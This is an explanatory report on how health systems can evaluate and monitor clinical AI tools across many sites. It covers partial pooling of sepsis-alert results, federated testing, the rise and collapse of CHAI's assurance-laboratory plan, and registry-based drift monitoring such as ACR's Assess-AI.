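τ² is the variance in true performance across sites, and σ² is the sampling variance, which measures how far chance can move one site's result. A site's own result gets more weight if sites truly differ (τ² is large) or if the site has many cases (σ² is small).

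Suppose a hospital in the network of 30 had an alert that caught only 10 of 20 cases. With τ² = 0.0064 and σ² = 0.0105, the weight on the hospital's own result, w, is about 0.38. The estimate is 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 70%, or about 62%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 75%. The hospital's own data alone would have given an estimate of 50% and an interval of 30% to 70%.

The table shows how the weight changes for hospitals whose alert caught half of their cases, assuming the pooled result stays at 70% and the standard deviation stays at 8 points.

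| Sepsis cases | Weight on own result | Interval from own cases only | Partially pooled estimate | Its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | 19% to 81% | 67% | 52% to 81% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 30% to 70% | 62% | 50% to 75% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 40% to 60% | 55% | 47% to 63% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 45% to 55% | 52% | 47% to 56% |

Pooling helps the smallest hospitals most, and a hospital with 400 cases gains almost nothing. Simulations in *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) show a similar pattern, though the study is about Job Corps, a US job-training program with many centers, and not AI. Models that estimate all centers together had the smallest errors in every setting but one, where they tied with the best alternative. They helped most where each center had few participants.

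Partial pooling also helps with decisions. Suppose the hospital will keep the alert only if it catches at least 60% of cases. Before the local test, the network's results implied an 89% chance that the alert met this standard at the hospital. After the alert caught 10 of 20 cases in the test, the chance fell to about 65%. The hospital might therefore keep the alert for another year and count again, whereas its own 50% result alone would have suggested switching it off.

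### When the sites are not comparable

The method assumes that, before seeing the results, nobody has reason to expect a particular site to do better or worse than the rest. The assumption fails if one hospital still runs the old version, uses a different cut-off or defines sepsis by billing codes. It also fails if the patients or the clinical routine differ in a way that affects the model. The new Epic model, for instance, cannot produce reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis before the model could score them. That share could be higher at a rural hospital whose laboratory closes at night.

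If the network ignores such differences, partial pooling can hide a failure. Suppose a faulty data connection leaves one hospital's alert without lab results, and the alert catches only 4 of 20 cases. The formula would pull the estimate from 20% up to 51%. The network should therefore check whether a result is plausible for a comparable site before averaging it. With the variances above, 95% of hospitals with 20 cases should catch at least 9 of them, so a hospital that catches 8 or fewer needs an investigation. The network can also pool separately for each software version, or adjust for known differences such as the share of cancer patients.

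Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* how large the differences between sites can be. They ran AI models that describe chest X-rays on images from three institutions and tried to predict how often each model would agree with an institution's own labels. One institution's images came from intensive-care patients, and some findings were present in nearly every labeled image. At the other two, findings were present in fewer than one image in ten. One model's accuracy at the intensive-care site differed by 37 points from its accuracy at the other two.

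The team compared ten ways of combining the other institutions' data with 25 to 200 local labels. They scored each by its Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. A form of partial pooling scored 0.0853, and an average that ignored differences between institutions scored 0.1177. But using the local labels alone scored 0.0855, practically the same as partial pooling. The gain from giving local data more weight came mostly from the intensive-care site. With only three institutions, nobody can estimate the variance between them well, which limits how well partial pooling can work.

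The intervals were also too narrow. The 95% intervals covered the true count 87% of the time, and only 78% at the intensive-care site. The interval of 50% to 75% in the sepsis example is probably too narrow for the same reason, since it treats the variance between hospitals as known. A network of 30 hospitals can estimate that variance better than a network of three, but it still has to check its intervals against later results.

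### Federated evaluation

Partial pooling needs only two counts from each hospital, the cases that occurred and the cases the alert caught, so patient records can stay where they are. Federated evaluation makes use of this by sending the model to each site's data and collecting only the scores.

MedPerf is an open platform for this kind of testing, run by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium for AI benchmarks. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the platform.

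1. A committee of clinicians and data scientists chooses the clinical question and the measurements. It packages the software that prepares the data and the software that computes the scores as containers, which are bundles that run the same way on any computer.
2. The developer puts the model in another container and registers it on MedPerf's server.
3. Each hospital runs the preparation software on its own data. It sends the server a description of the dataset and a digital fingerprint, so that others can later confirm that the data did not change.
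4. The hospital and the committee agree to take part in the same benchmark, and the hospital downloads the approved models.
5. The models run on the hospital's computers, and the scoring software compares their output with the hospital's reference answers.
6. Hospital staff look at the scores and decide whether to upload them. The committee then combines the results from all sites.

The organizers of a 2022 challenge on outlining brain tumors in MRI scans used MedPerf to run 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. They later reported that models performed well on average but failed badly on some sites' scans. A single pooled score would not have shown those failures.

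A sepsis model that runs only inside Epic's software can't be packaged in a container, but hospitals that use it already store its scores, so they only have to share the analysis. Wong and colleagues did this without a platform. Each of the four health systems analyzed its own stays by a common method, and the team combined the results without exchanging patient data.

Federated evaluation keeps patients' records hidden from the other hospitals, the organizers and the vendor. It also protects the test, since a developer who never sees the cases cannot tune a model to them. Some information can still leak through the scores. If a hospital reports that its alert caught 14 of 20 cases and a week later reports 14 of 21, anyone who knows which patient was added can tell that the patient had sepsis and the alert missed it. Releasing results once a year for a fixed group of patients avoids this.

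Hiding small numbers is another safeguard, but it hurts small sites most. The agency that runs Medicare bars researchers from publishing counts of 1 to 10 patients from its data. Under such a rule, the hospital whose alert caught 14 of 20 cases could not report the six it missed. Cryptographic software can get around this by adding up the hospitals' numbers without revealing any of them. The coordinator then publishes only the pooled sensitivity and the variance between sites, and each hospital calculates its own partially pooled estimate in private.

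The hospital also takes on a risk by running other people's software next to its patient data. Its IT staff need to block the container's access to the network while the model runs. Vendors risk having their models copied when the models are on someone else's computer, so some may refuse to take part.

The largest remaining task for each site is to prepare the reference answers by deciding which patients had sepsis, using the same rule as every other site. Wong and colleagues used a published definition that software can apply to records of lab results, cultures and antibiotics, but they note that it agrees imperfectly with doctors who read the charts. Each site also needs data in the common format, approval from an ethics board (all four health systems obtained their own) and a computer that can run the model. A community clinic that can do none of this could contribute through a registry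 that collects results automatically, or rely on a laboratory that holds its own test data.

Federated evaluation may be the only way to test a system on rare conditions. Bielick and colleagues want every hospital to test locally, but they accept that this can be statistically infeasible for rare conditions. They suggest that similar institutions pool their data, or that hospitals rely on regional and national tests and document the uncertainty. A hospital could also limit the system to common conditions and leave rare cases to human judgment.

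### Language models and written cases

A sepsis alert produces one number per patient, which can eventually be checked against the outcome. A language model produces text, and its performance depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. When Yu and colleagues asked one of their X-ray models for a statement on six findings at once, it marked every finding absent in all 60,070 judgments. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each finding, it marked every one present. A pooled result for a language model therefore applies only to sites that use the same model, instructions and settings.

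Testers can write a case by hand or simulate one instead of waiting for patients, and every site can use it. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, recommend testing medical imaging AI on deliberately difficult cases, which testers can base on known clinical pitfalls or create by corrupting real data. They warn that synthetic data may not represent real conditions. The warning also applies to text, since clinicians could usually tell Canvas Medical's artificial visits from real ones.

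Written cases suit towns, which have no equivalent of a patient chart to check a chatbot against. Suppose 20 towns use the same chatbot and each writes 15 questions, including awkward ones about missed tax deadlines or a resident facing eviction. If the chatbot gives no harmful answer to any of the 300, the true rate of harmful answers to questions of this kind is probably below 1%. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. With only one town's 15 questions, the limit would be about 20%. Asking the same 15 questions 20 times each would not help much, because repeated answers to one question are not independent.

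The 1% applies to questions like the ones the towns wrote, and the test gives no information about questions nobody thought of. Written cases also deliberately include a larger share of hard questions than residents ask, so the failure rate on the test can be much higher than in daily use.

Each site can correct for part of this by weighting the shared results by its own mix of questions. If the chatbot gets 2% of questions about opening hours wrong and 20% of questions about taxes, a town where taxes make up 10% of questions should expect errors in about 4% of answers, and a town where they make up 40% should expect about 9%. The weighting requires only a log of what residents ask, but each town would still have to supply the correct answers to questions with local answers, such as tax deadlines.

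Hospitals can do the same with clinical cases, although few evaluations have yet used real ones. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, 5% of which used real patient data. They also cite stress tests in which leading models still answered correctly after testers removed essential information, but failed after minor changes in wording. A shared set of written cases can include such variations by describing the same patient in several ways or leaving out a key lab result. A small hospital could then add a few dozen of its own real cases to check whether the shared set resembles its patients at all.

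## Laboratories that test AI products for many buyers

Federated evaluation requires each hospital to do work such as preparing reference answers and running the software. An assurance laboratory does most of that work for buyers. It tests AI products on its own or borrowed data and gives the same report to many buyers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which co-wrote the hospital guidance with the Joint Commission, made the most ambitious attempt to build such laboratories. It planned a US network of about 30 but abandoned the plan in 2025.

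### From submission to report

BeeKeeperAI is a Texas testing company whose software, EscrowAI, lets a developer test a model on a hospital's records without the developer seeing the records or the hospital seeing the model (CHAI, *BeeKeeperAI*).

1. The developer specifies the records the model needs, including which patients and which lab results, scans or notes.
2. The developer and the hospital sign off on a project document. It sets out the specification, the results that the test must produce, and any conflicts of interest.
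3. The hospital assembles the records and attests that they meet the specification. The developer never sees these records, which testers call held-out data.
4. The model runs inside the hospital's own computing environment, in a sealed area of the processor that protects the data and the model from inspection. BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of either.
5. The software scores the model and logs which versions of the model and the data it used. The records include demographic and social information, so the analysis can compare groups of patients.
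6. The developer receives a performance report, which it can show to buyers.

The developer writes the specification, so it can influence the result. If it asks only for patients with complete lab results, the model may score better than it would at a hospital where many results are missing. CHAI forbids both sides from withholding unfavorable data or tying payment to a good result. If BeeKeeperAI does not enforce the conflict-of-interest rules, CHAI can send a warning, then suspend its certification for three months, then remove it for at least a year. One of the data suppliers, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, also invests in BeeKeeperAI, as both CHAI and the company disclose.

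The developer also decides whether and when its results appear in CHAI's registry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Suppose 20 products are on sale, half of them good and half poor, and the developers of five good and five poor products have them tested. If only the good results are published, buyers see five favorable reports. Ten of the other 15 products are poor, so a missing report is a bad sign, but a hospital cannot tell whether a product failed or was never tested. If the laboratory published every result, the hospital could rule out the five that failed.

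Prices are also private. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, told Fierce Healthcare that testing a simple model could take a week or two and was "not particularly expensive". Long projects and those that use scans or genetic data cost more. CHAI had earlier expected evaluations to cost thousands of dollars rather than millions, according to the Health Podcast Network.

### Assurance, audit and certification

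People in this field use "audit" and "assurance" loosely, but the difference affects what a buyer can conclude. In accounting, an audit checks a company's statements against the activities they describe, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. There, an audit checks a system's outcomes, usually after launch, to find where it breaks the rules. Assurance also covers how people designed and introduced the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. An audit can be one part of assurance.

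By that standard, a laboratory test is only part of assurance, because it measures outcomes on one dataset at one time. CHAI used the word more broadly, to mean independent evidence about a product. Kim and colleagues built a fuller assurance method, with interviews for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric of good practice for each stage, and a report template. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance allocation tool at a public agency, and asked six experts to review the method. The trials revealed problems specific to each system. The method could suit a town better than a laboratory test, since a housing tool may have no later outcome to score it against. But it needs a trained assessor and many people's time, and the team did not try to show that a good process causes good results.

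Certification means that a body confirms that something meets a written standard, so it matters what is being certified. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits health care organizations, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, describes them as a standard for responsible governance. Such an accreditation covers how a company manages AI, so a hospital cannot use it to learn how many heart failure patients a particular model will miss. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories themselves against ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

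### The plan for 30 laboratories

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. CHAI's leaders published their proposal in *JAMA* in December 2023. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues pointed out that there was no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively. They called for a public-private partnership to create one, with laboratories that would apply common practices and share their reports widely.

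According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*, they also considered local, government-run and commercial laboratories, and proposed starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches. In Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and Paul Cerrato explained the choice. Small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every provider ran its own laboratory, and laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. But a national network would also fall short if it ignored how local clinicians work.

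In March 2024, CHAI was a new nonprofit with Anderson as chief executive, and it expected to have about 30 laboratories that year. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that Anderson compared the plan to *Consumer Reports* and promised public report cards for every model tested. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the laboratories' hosts. By October, CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* listed rural clinics without in-house expertise among the intended users. The laboratories would check a tool's accuracy and bias, simulate its introduction, study its usability and monitor it after launch. Their work would complement local validation. CHAI (2024) published a draft certification program that month and aimed to finish it by April 2025.

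That same month, about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the laboratories would work. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* lists some of their questions: who the main customers would be, who would pay for a test, how providers with little funding would get the results, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

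If vendors pay for testing, they will prefer a laboratory that gives good marks and lets them keep bad ones private. If hospitals pay, the rural clinics that CHAI wanted to help can least afford it. If the results are public, as CHAI had promised, each hospital can wait for another to pay. Public money would have solved the payment problem, and the Biden administration showed some interest. In September 2024, Andrea Palm, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced that the government would launch a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what the announcement meant.

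### The end of the plan

Anderson dates the collapse to around the beginning of President Trump's second term in early 2025. He describes a series of conversations, including one with a hospital that he called among the best resourced in the country. It was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to add more. Anderson concluded that doctors and nurses cared most about monitoring after launch, not about tests before purchase as CHAI had expected.

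CHAI kept the change quiet until June 2025, and Anderson told members that month that the laboratories were "not dead". By then CHAI had certified BeeKeeperAI to test chronic heart failure models on records from Mount Sinai and from Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. At the launch in May, no model was in testing or in the pipeline. Blum blamed this partly on vendors, saying that many had products that were not ready and that for those already selling one, another validation "could create waves". He hoped to support dozens of uses within three to six months. As of early December 2026, no results from the heart failure tests appear to be public.

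Blum's remark suggests a second reason for the collapse. An independent test can lose sales for a vendor that already has customers, and nobody required vendors to take one. Anderson's explanation may also fit large hospitals better than small ones. A wealthy academic center can test a product before buying it, so it needs help with monitoring instead. The rural clinics on CHAI's list of intended users could neither test products nor monitor them, and nothing in Anderson's account suggests that they lost interest in tests.

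CHAI turned from laboratories to vetting companies that sell AI governance software. In June 2025 it named Signal1, LensAI, ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum as "assurance resource providers", a label it also gave to BeeKeeperAI. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that many of the new providers came from a group of at least 32 companies he had once counted as interested in testing AI tools. Signal1's chief operating officer, Mara Lederman, knew little about the laboratories because her company joined after that effort ended. Signal1 helps a hospital keep track of its own tools, so the hospital has to buy the software and employ someone to act on it, whereas a laboratory report would have given the hospital a finding.

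In February 2026, CHAI asked the companies to stop describing themselves as certified and moved them into a Partner Program. Ferrum's chief executive, Pelu Tran, called the program a "shared reference point" for how companies develop and evaluate their products (CHAI, 2026). *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that CHAI has since turned to practical guides, including some for public health agencies that use generative AI. But by December 2026 Anderson was again stressing the problem that the laboratories had been designed to solve. He said the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

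### The dispute over who should do the testing

The political argument began well before the plan collapsed. Two federal officials sat on CHAI's board as nonvoting members: Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT, and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's digital health center. At a congressional hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the laboratories showed signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA that small businesses were not guaranteed a place in CHAI's governance. Both officials left the board in July.

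Startup investors made a similar case. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* cites Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that large companies have an incentive to seize the market in the name of safety. The firm stood to gain from lighter review, but there was a real conflict of interest. Duke and Stanford build their own clinical models, so either could have ended up testing a startup's product that competed with its own.

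In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (October 2025), Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused the Biden administration of outsourcing regulation to CHAI, which they said large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded. They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. O'Neill told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors for analysis. O'Neill and Makary did not say who else would test products for hospitals that cannot do it themselves.

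CHAI's defenders reply that it has no regulatory power. Anderson called its work voluntary in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review). He told Gizmodo that 700 of its 3,000 members were startups, and that each company gets only one seat in a working group. But founding partners such as Google also had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reports to the directors. A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if enough hospitals ask for it, though CHAI never got close to that point.

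CHAI's funding adds to the suspicion. Founding health systems including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare, which did not specify whether that was the total or the amount each pledged. Some startups give CHAI a share of their revenue, on undisclosed terms, instead of paying a membership fee. This gives CHAI a financial interest in companies it presents as trusted partners.

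Microsoft and Amazon, both founding partners, left CHAI in 2025. Fierce Healthcare links both departures to the officials' attack, but the dates fit Microsoft better, since Amazon had already left in the summer, according to OR Manager (2025). STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported that Microsoft was still reviewing its membership on October 10, and that neither company indicated a connection with the administration's actions. CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before the attack, but the attack ruled out federal money for a second attempt under this administration.

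An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that it had brought together a large and motivated coalition and "thus far failed to deliver". The executive also thought the conflict with the administration had improved CHAI by making it more attentive to its members. Lederman defended CHAI's frequent changes of plan as normal for a startup, but that defense is less convincing for a body that hospitals were supposed to rely on for years than for a software company.

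### Two other designs

The American Heart Association opened a smaller laboratory in October 2025 with Dandelion Health, which holds de-identified patient records from several health systems. The laboratory tests models that predict heart disease and related conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that the developer pays, Dandelion runs the test, and a panel of experts from large and small health systems adds clinical recommendations. The developer receives one report on technical performance and another that estimates the economic effect for customers. The narrow scope makes testing easier because one set of records and one group of specialists can serve many products.

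Dandelion can also assemble a proxy dataset, a subset of its records that resembles the patients of a particular health system. Fierce Healthcare describes this as "not exactly local validation", but it gives a small hospital an idea of how a model might perform there. The vendor can request it for a hospital it hopes to sell to, and use the resulting document as both evidence and sales material.

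In July 2026, the vendor Ultromics announced findings from the laboratory on its product EchoGo Heart Failure, which analyzes heart ultrasound scans for a type of heart failure that doctors often miss. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the product could have found the disease an average of 263 days earlier in patients whose diagnosis would otherwise have come late. Over five years, there would be 477 fewer deaths and 406 fewer hospital admissions per 10,000 patients, and a health system could earn up to $1.9 million in additional revenue.

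These figures, including the 477 survivors, are modelled estimates rather than observed outcomes. They depend on doctors acting on the earlier finding, which is harder where the nearest cardiologist is hours away. A hospital also needs to know how many cases the product misses and how many healthy patients it flags. Accuracy studies measure both directly. Akerman, Al-Roub and colleagues (2025) enrolled patients for one such study, *External validation of artificial intelligence for detection of heart failure*, which tested AI on the same condition.

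In the Nordic countries, Stummer, Tsai and colleagues have proposed regional "assurance nodes" for AI that works with text in primary care (*Misaligned by design*, 2026). The nodes would sit within existing bodies: the national medicines agencies, the organizations that certify medical devices in Europe, and research networks of family doctors. They would test products in the languages that patients speak and on the mix of illnesses that family doctors see. Before the test, they would set the largest acceptable gap between patient groups, and they would repeat the assessment after every substantial update.

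Stummer and colleagues propose a way to pay for assessments, a question CHAI's members left open. Vendors would pay a fee into a common pool, and the system would assign each an assessor, so the assessor's income would not depend on whether the vendor liked the result. Public money would cover monitoring after launch, which no vendor has an incentive to fund, and all results would be public, including failures. The plan, which is still only a proposal, has advantages that the United States lacks, such as national patient registers and agencies with a legal mandate.

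| | CHAI's 2024 plan | BeeKeeperAI's heart failure tests | American Heart Association laboratory | Nordic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Undecided | Developer | Developer | Vendors through a pool, plus public money |
| Whose records | Those of about 30 sites | Mount Sinai and Morehouse | Dandelion's network | Regional registers and practices |
| Are results public? | Yes, all | If the vendor agrees | Vendor announced one in 2026 | Yes, all |
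| Help with local fit | Some simulation, alongside local checks | None | Proxy dataset | Regional testing, trials in practices |
| Status in December 2026 | Abandoned | No public results | Operating | Not yet built |

### Whether one central test can serve a rural hospital

At a conference in October 2024, Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said that hospitals need to validate AI where they use it, and that he knew of no US health system able to do so. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reports his remarks and describes the experience of Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centers in the Midwest. A data team there checks every new AI product, but the work takes a lot of staff time and still relies on outside studies, which a 25-bed hospital would need even more. David Newman, one of Sanford's chief medical officers, doubted that smaller systems could keep up such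 checks.

Epic's first sepsis model shows why a laboratory needs records from several different places. The model fell short of its advertised AUROC at all nine hospitals in the network that Patel and colleagues describe, so a laboratory at any one of them would have exposed the problem. But Wong and colleagues studied the same version at four health systems, and at the one where it performed best, it did as well as Epic had claimed. A laboratory that used only that system's records would have confirmed the vendor's figures and missed the problem.

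A central laboratory's result is most useful when it is far from the standard a hospital has set. Suppose a hospital wants an alert to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases, and true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example. If the laboratory has measured average sensitivity precisely, the chance that a product meets the standard at this hospital is as follows.

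| Average sensitivity in the central test | Hospital is typical of the test sites | Products do 10 points worse at rural hospitals | Products do 10 points better at rural hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | Below 1% | 27% |
| 62% | 60% | 16% | 93% |
| 75% | 97% | 73% | Above 99% |

The hospital can safely skip the 45% product unless there is reason to think it does better in rural places, which is possible because Epic's first model did worse where patients were sicker. The test result is little help in judging the 62% product, which needs a local check before anyone relies on it. The 75% product looks good, but if rural performance is worse, it still fails the standard at about one in four rural hospitals. This supports using a central test as a filter. A rural hospital considering five alerts can drop the clear failures and use its few staff hours on the one or two that remain.

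A good report can also help a hospital judge whether a model suits its own patients, if it gives the model's sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly does not flag) at the cut-off that hospitals will use. For example, if a heart failure model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%, about 32% of its warnings are correct when 8% of the patients tested have the condition, but only about 10% are correct when 2% have it. A hospital can make this calculation from its own rate of heart failure without running the model.

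A laboratory cannot find a broken data connection in La Grande or tell whether a night nurse there has time to respond to a warning. It also depends on vendors to submit their products. Current laboratories do not test the products small hospitals are most likely to buy. They have concentrated on models that predict heart disease, but small hospitals lag in using predictive AI, not generative AI. To help them, a laboratory would have to test AI note-takers on recorded or simulated visits, as Canvas Medical did with its own product, and repeat the tests after each major update.

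## Shared monitoring after a system is in use

A laboratory test before purchase cannot catch drift, which is a change in a tool's performance over time. Drift can occur when a hospital replaces a scanner, a vendor updates its software or clinicians start to use the tool differently. A monitoring registry looks for drift by collecting results from many sites and showing each site how its results compare with the others. When CHAI gave up its laboratories, Brian Anderson concluded that clinicians cared most about monitoring tools already in use. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional society for US radiologists, had already opened a registry for this, Assess-AI, in November 2024. ACR (2024) called it the first AI quality registry in the world.

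### How Assess-AI measures agreement

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The tool marks a scan positive or negative, and a radiologist writes a report. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the hospital sends the registry the tool's result, the text of the report, the patient's demographics, and data about the scan, such as the equipment and its software version. The data pass through ACR Connect, free software that the hospital installs on its own server or private cloud. ACR Connect helps staff remove identifying details, and the only protected information that must leave the hospital is the date of the scan. The hospital is responsible for removing the rest and can preview the data before sending them.

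Radiologists write their reports in free text, so the registry uses a commercial language model to extract findings that software can compare, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding. ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labeled the case. A case is concordant if this finding matches the tool's result, and the concordance rate is the share of concordant cases.

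The hospital receives a dashboard that ACR updates monthly. According to ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), the dashboard shows the hospital's concordance rate for one algorithm and one use, next to the national rate. Hospitals cannot see one another's figures, but they can compare themselves with similar facilities, such as other rural ones. ACR (2026) lists twelve supported uses, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs, spine fractures and breast density.

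The hospital has to act on the results itself. The guide describes dashboards that staff open, not warnings that ACR sends, so somebody has to look every month. If disagreements increase, staff can match the anonymous cases to their own records and view the scan, the report and the AI result together. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two of whom work for ACR, advise hospitals in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* to decide beforehand what level of disagreement will start a review. They give the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers concordance. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would reveal the connection, and the hospital could then adjust the settings with the vendor or pause the tool.

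As of early December 2026, ACR does not appear to have published the number of participating sites or any results from the registry, so it is unknown how often the registry has led a hospital to find and fix a fault. ACR's 2026 journal article on Assess-AI covers the service's design, infrastructure and functions. The wider literature has the same gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but that there was no common standard for alarm thresholds and responses, and little evidence from systems in routine use.

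### Why a registry needs two kinds of alarm

Suppose a tool agrees with radiologists 92% of the time, and a site reads 100 cases a month. The standard error of one month's result is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points. A fall to 88% is 1.5 standard errors. An unchanged tool would score 88% or lower in about one month in ten, so the site would reasonably treat the fall as noise.

Thirty such sites together read 3,000 cases a month, which cuts the standard error to 0.5 points. If a vendor update lowers agreement by 4 points at every site, the pooled rate falls by about eight standard errors, so the registry can detect the problem in the first month.

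| Results examined | Cases | Standard error | Size of a 4-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one month | 100 | 2.7 points | 1.5 standard errors |
| One site, three months | 300 | 1.6 points | 2.6 standard errors |
| One site, six months | 600 | 1.1 points | 3.6 standard errors |
| 30 sites, one month | 3,000 | 0.5 points | 8.1 standard errors |

The pooled rate is nearly useless for detecting a fault at a single site. If one site's rate falls by 4 points, the average across all 30 falls by only 0.13 points. Even a fall to 75% would lower the average by less than 0.6 points, about one standard error, while the site's own result would be six standard errors below normal. A registry therefore needs one alarm for the pooled results and a separate alarm for each site.

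The alarm threshold for each site has to balance false alarms against missed faults. An alarm set at 14 or more disagreements in 100 cases will go off falsely in about 3% of months, or about ten times a year across the 30 sites, and will catch a real fall to 88% in only about three months out of ten. Combining several months of results is more reliable but leaves patients unprotected in the meantime. Cumulative sum charts are a common compromise. They add up small deviations and trigger an alarm once the total passes a limit, so they detect large faults quickly and small ones eventually. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service, applied such charts to the outputs of two chest X-ray tools.

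The pooled alarm also has to group sites by product and version. If only 10 of the 30 sites use the updated tool, the overall average falls by 1.3 points, less than three standard errors, but the average of those 10 sites falls by 4 points, nearly five standard errors. Assess-AI's national dashboard combines all vendors, so the algorithm-specific reports are better for spotting a bad update.

Small sites can also misread the benchmark. The dashboard draws a 95% interval around the national rate, which for 3,000 cases would be about one point either side of 92%. A typical site with 100 cases would fall outside it by chance alone in most months. The site needs an interval around its own result or, better, a partially pooled estimate.

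### When agreement is misleading

A tool's concordance rate can stay high even after the tool stops working. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have a brain bleed. The tool finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 7 other patients, so it disagrees with the radiologist in 8 cases and the concordance rate is 92%. If a software fault then stops it from flagging anyone, it disagrees only on the 5 bleeds, and the rate rises to 95%. An alarm triggered by falling agreement would miss this failure. Sites should track missed findings and false alerts separately, along with how often the tool flags anything.

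The reference finding can also be wrong, because the language model can misread a report. If it misread 2% of reports, a tool that actually agreed with radiologists 94% of the time would score about 92%. ACR says it tests its prompts and models and monitors their performance. Changing the language model could still shift every site's results at once, as a vendor update would, but it would probably affect several vendors' products together.

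The radiologist's judgment is a weak standard for checking the tool if the radiologist has already seen its result. If radiologists began to defer to the tool in 3 of the 8 disagreements in the example, concordance would rise to 95%, although the tool would be no better and some of the reports might now be wrong. In the FAMOS study, agreement between readers and AI stayed stable at one trust and rose over three months at the other. The study links the rise to changing reliance on automation, but the researchers ran the tools on past X-rays to simulate live use, so it could have another cause.

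If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry counts the case as agreement. Only follow-up, such as a second scan a week later, would reveal the error, and hospitals do not send Assess-AI information about what happened to patients afterward. A hospital could partly make up for this by having a radiologist reread a few scans each month without seeing the AI result or the first report. A tool that drafts the report makes the problem worse, because the final report starts from the tool's words. ACR said in July 2026 that it was working on an automated way to assess such tools in Assess-AI.

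Many tools outside radiology lack even this reference. Radiologists write a report on every scan whether or not AI has read it, but nobody writes a second note after each visit to compare with an AI note-taker's draft.

### ARCH-AI and the work of taking part

ACR links the registry to a recognition program, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which it launched in 2024. Under ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, a site declares that it has a governance group, an inventory of its AI models, a security or compliance check before launch, a process for testing models on local data, training for users, and a way to monitor performance. The governance group needs at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, which some small hospitals can provide. Recognized sites get a badge to display in their waiting rooms.

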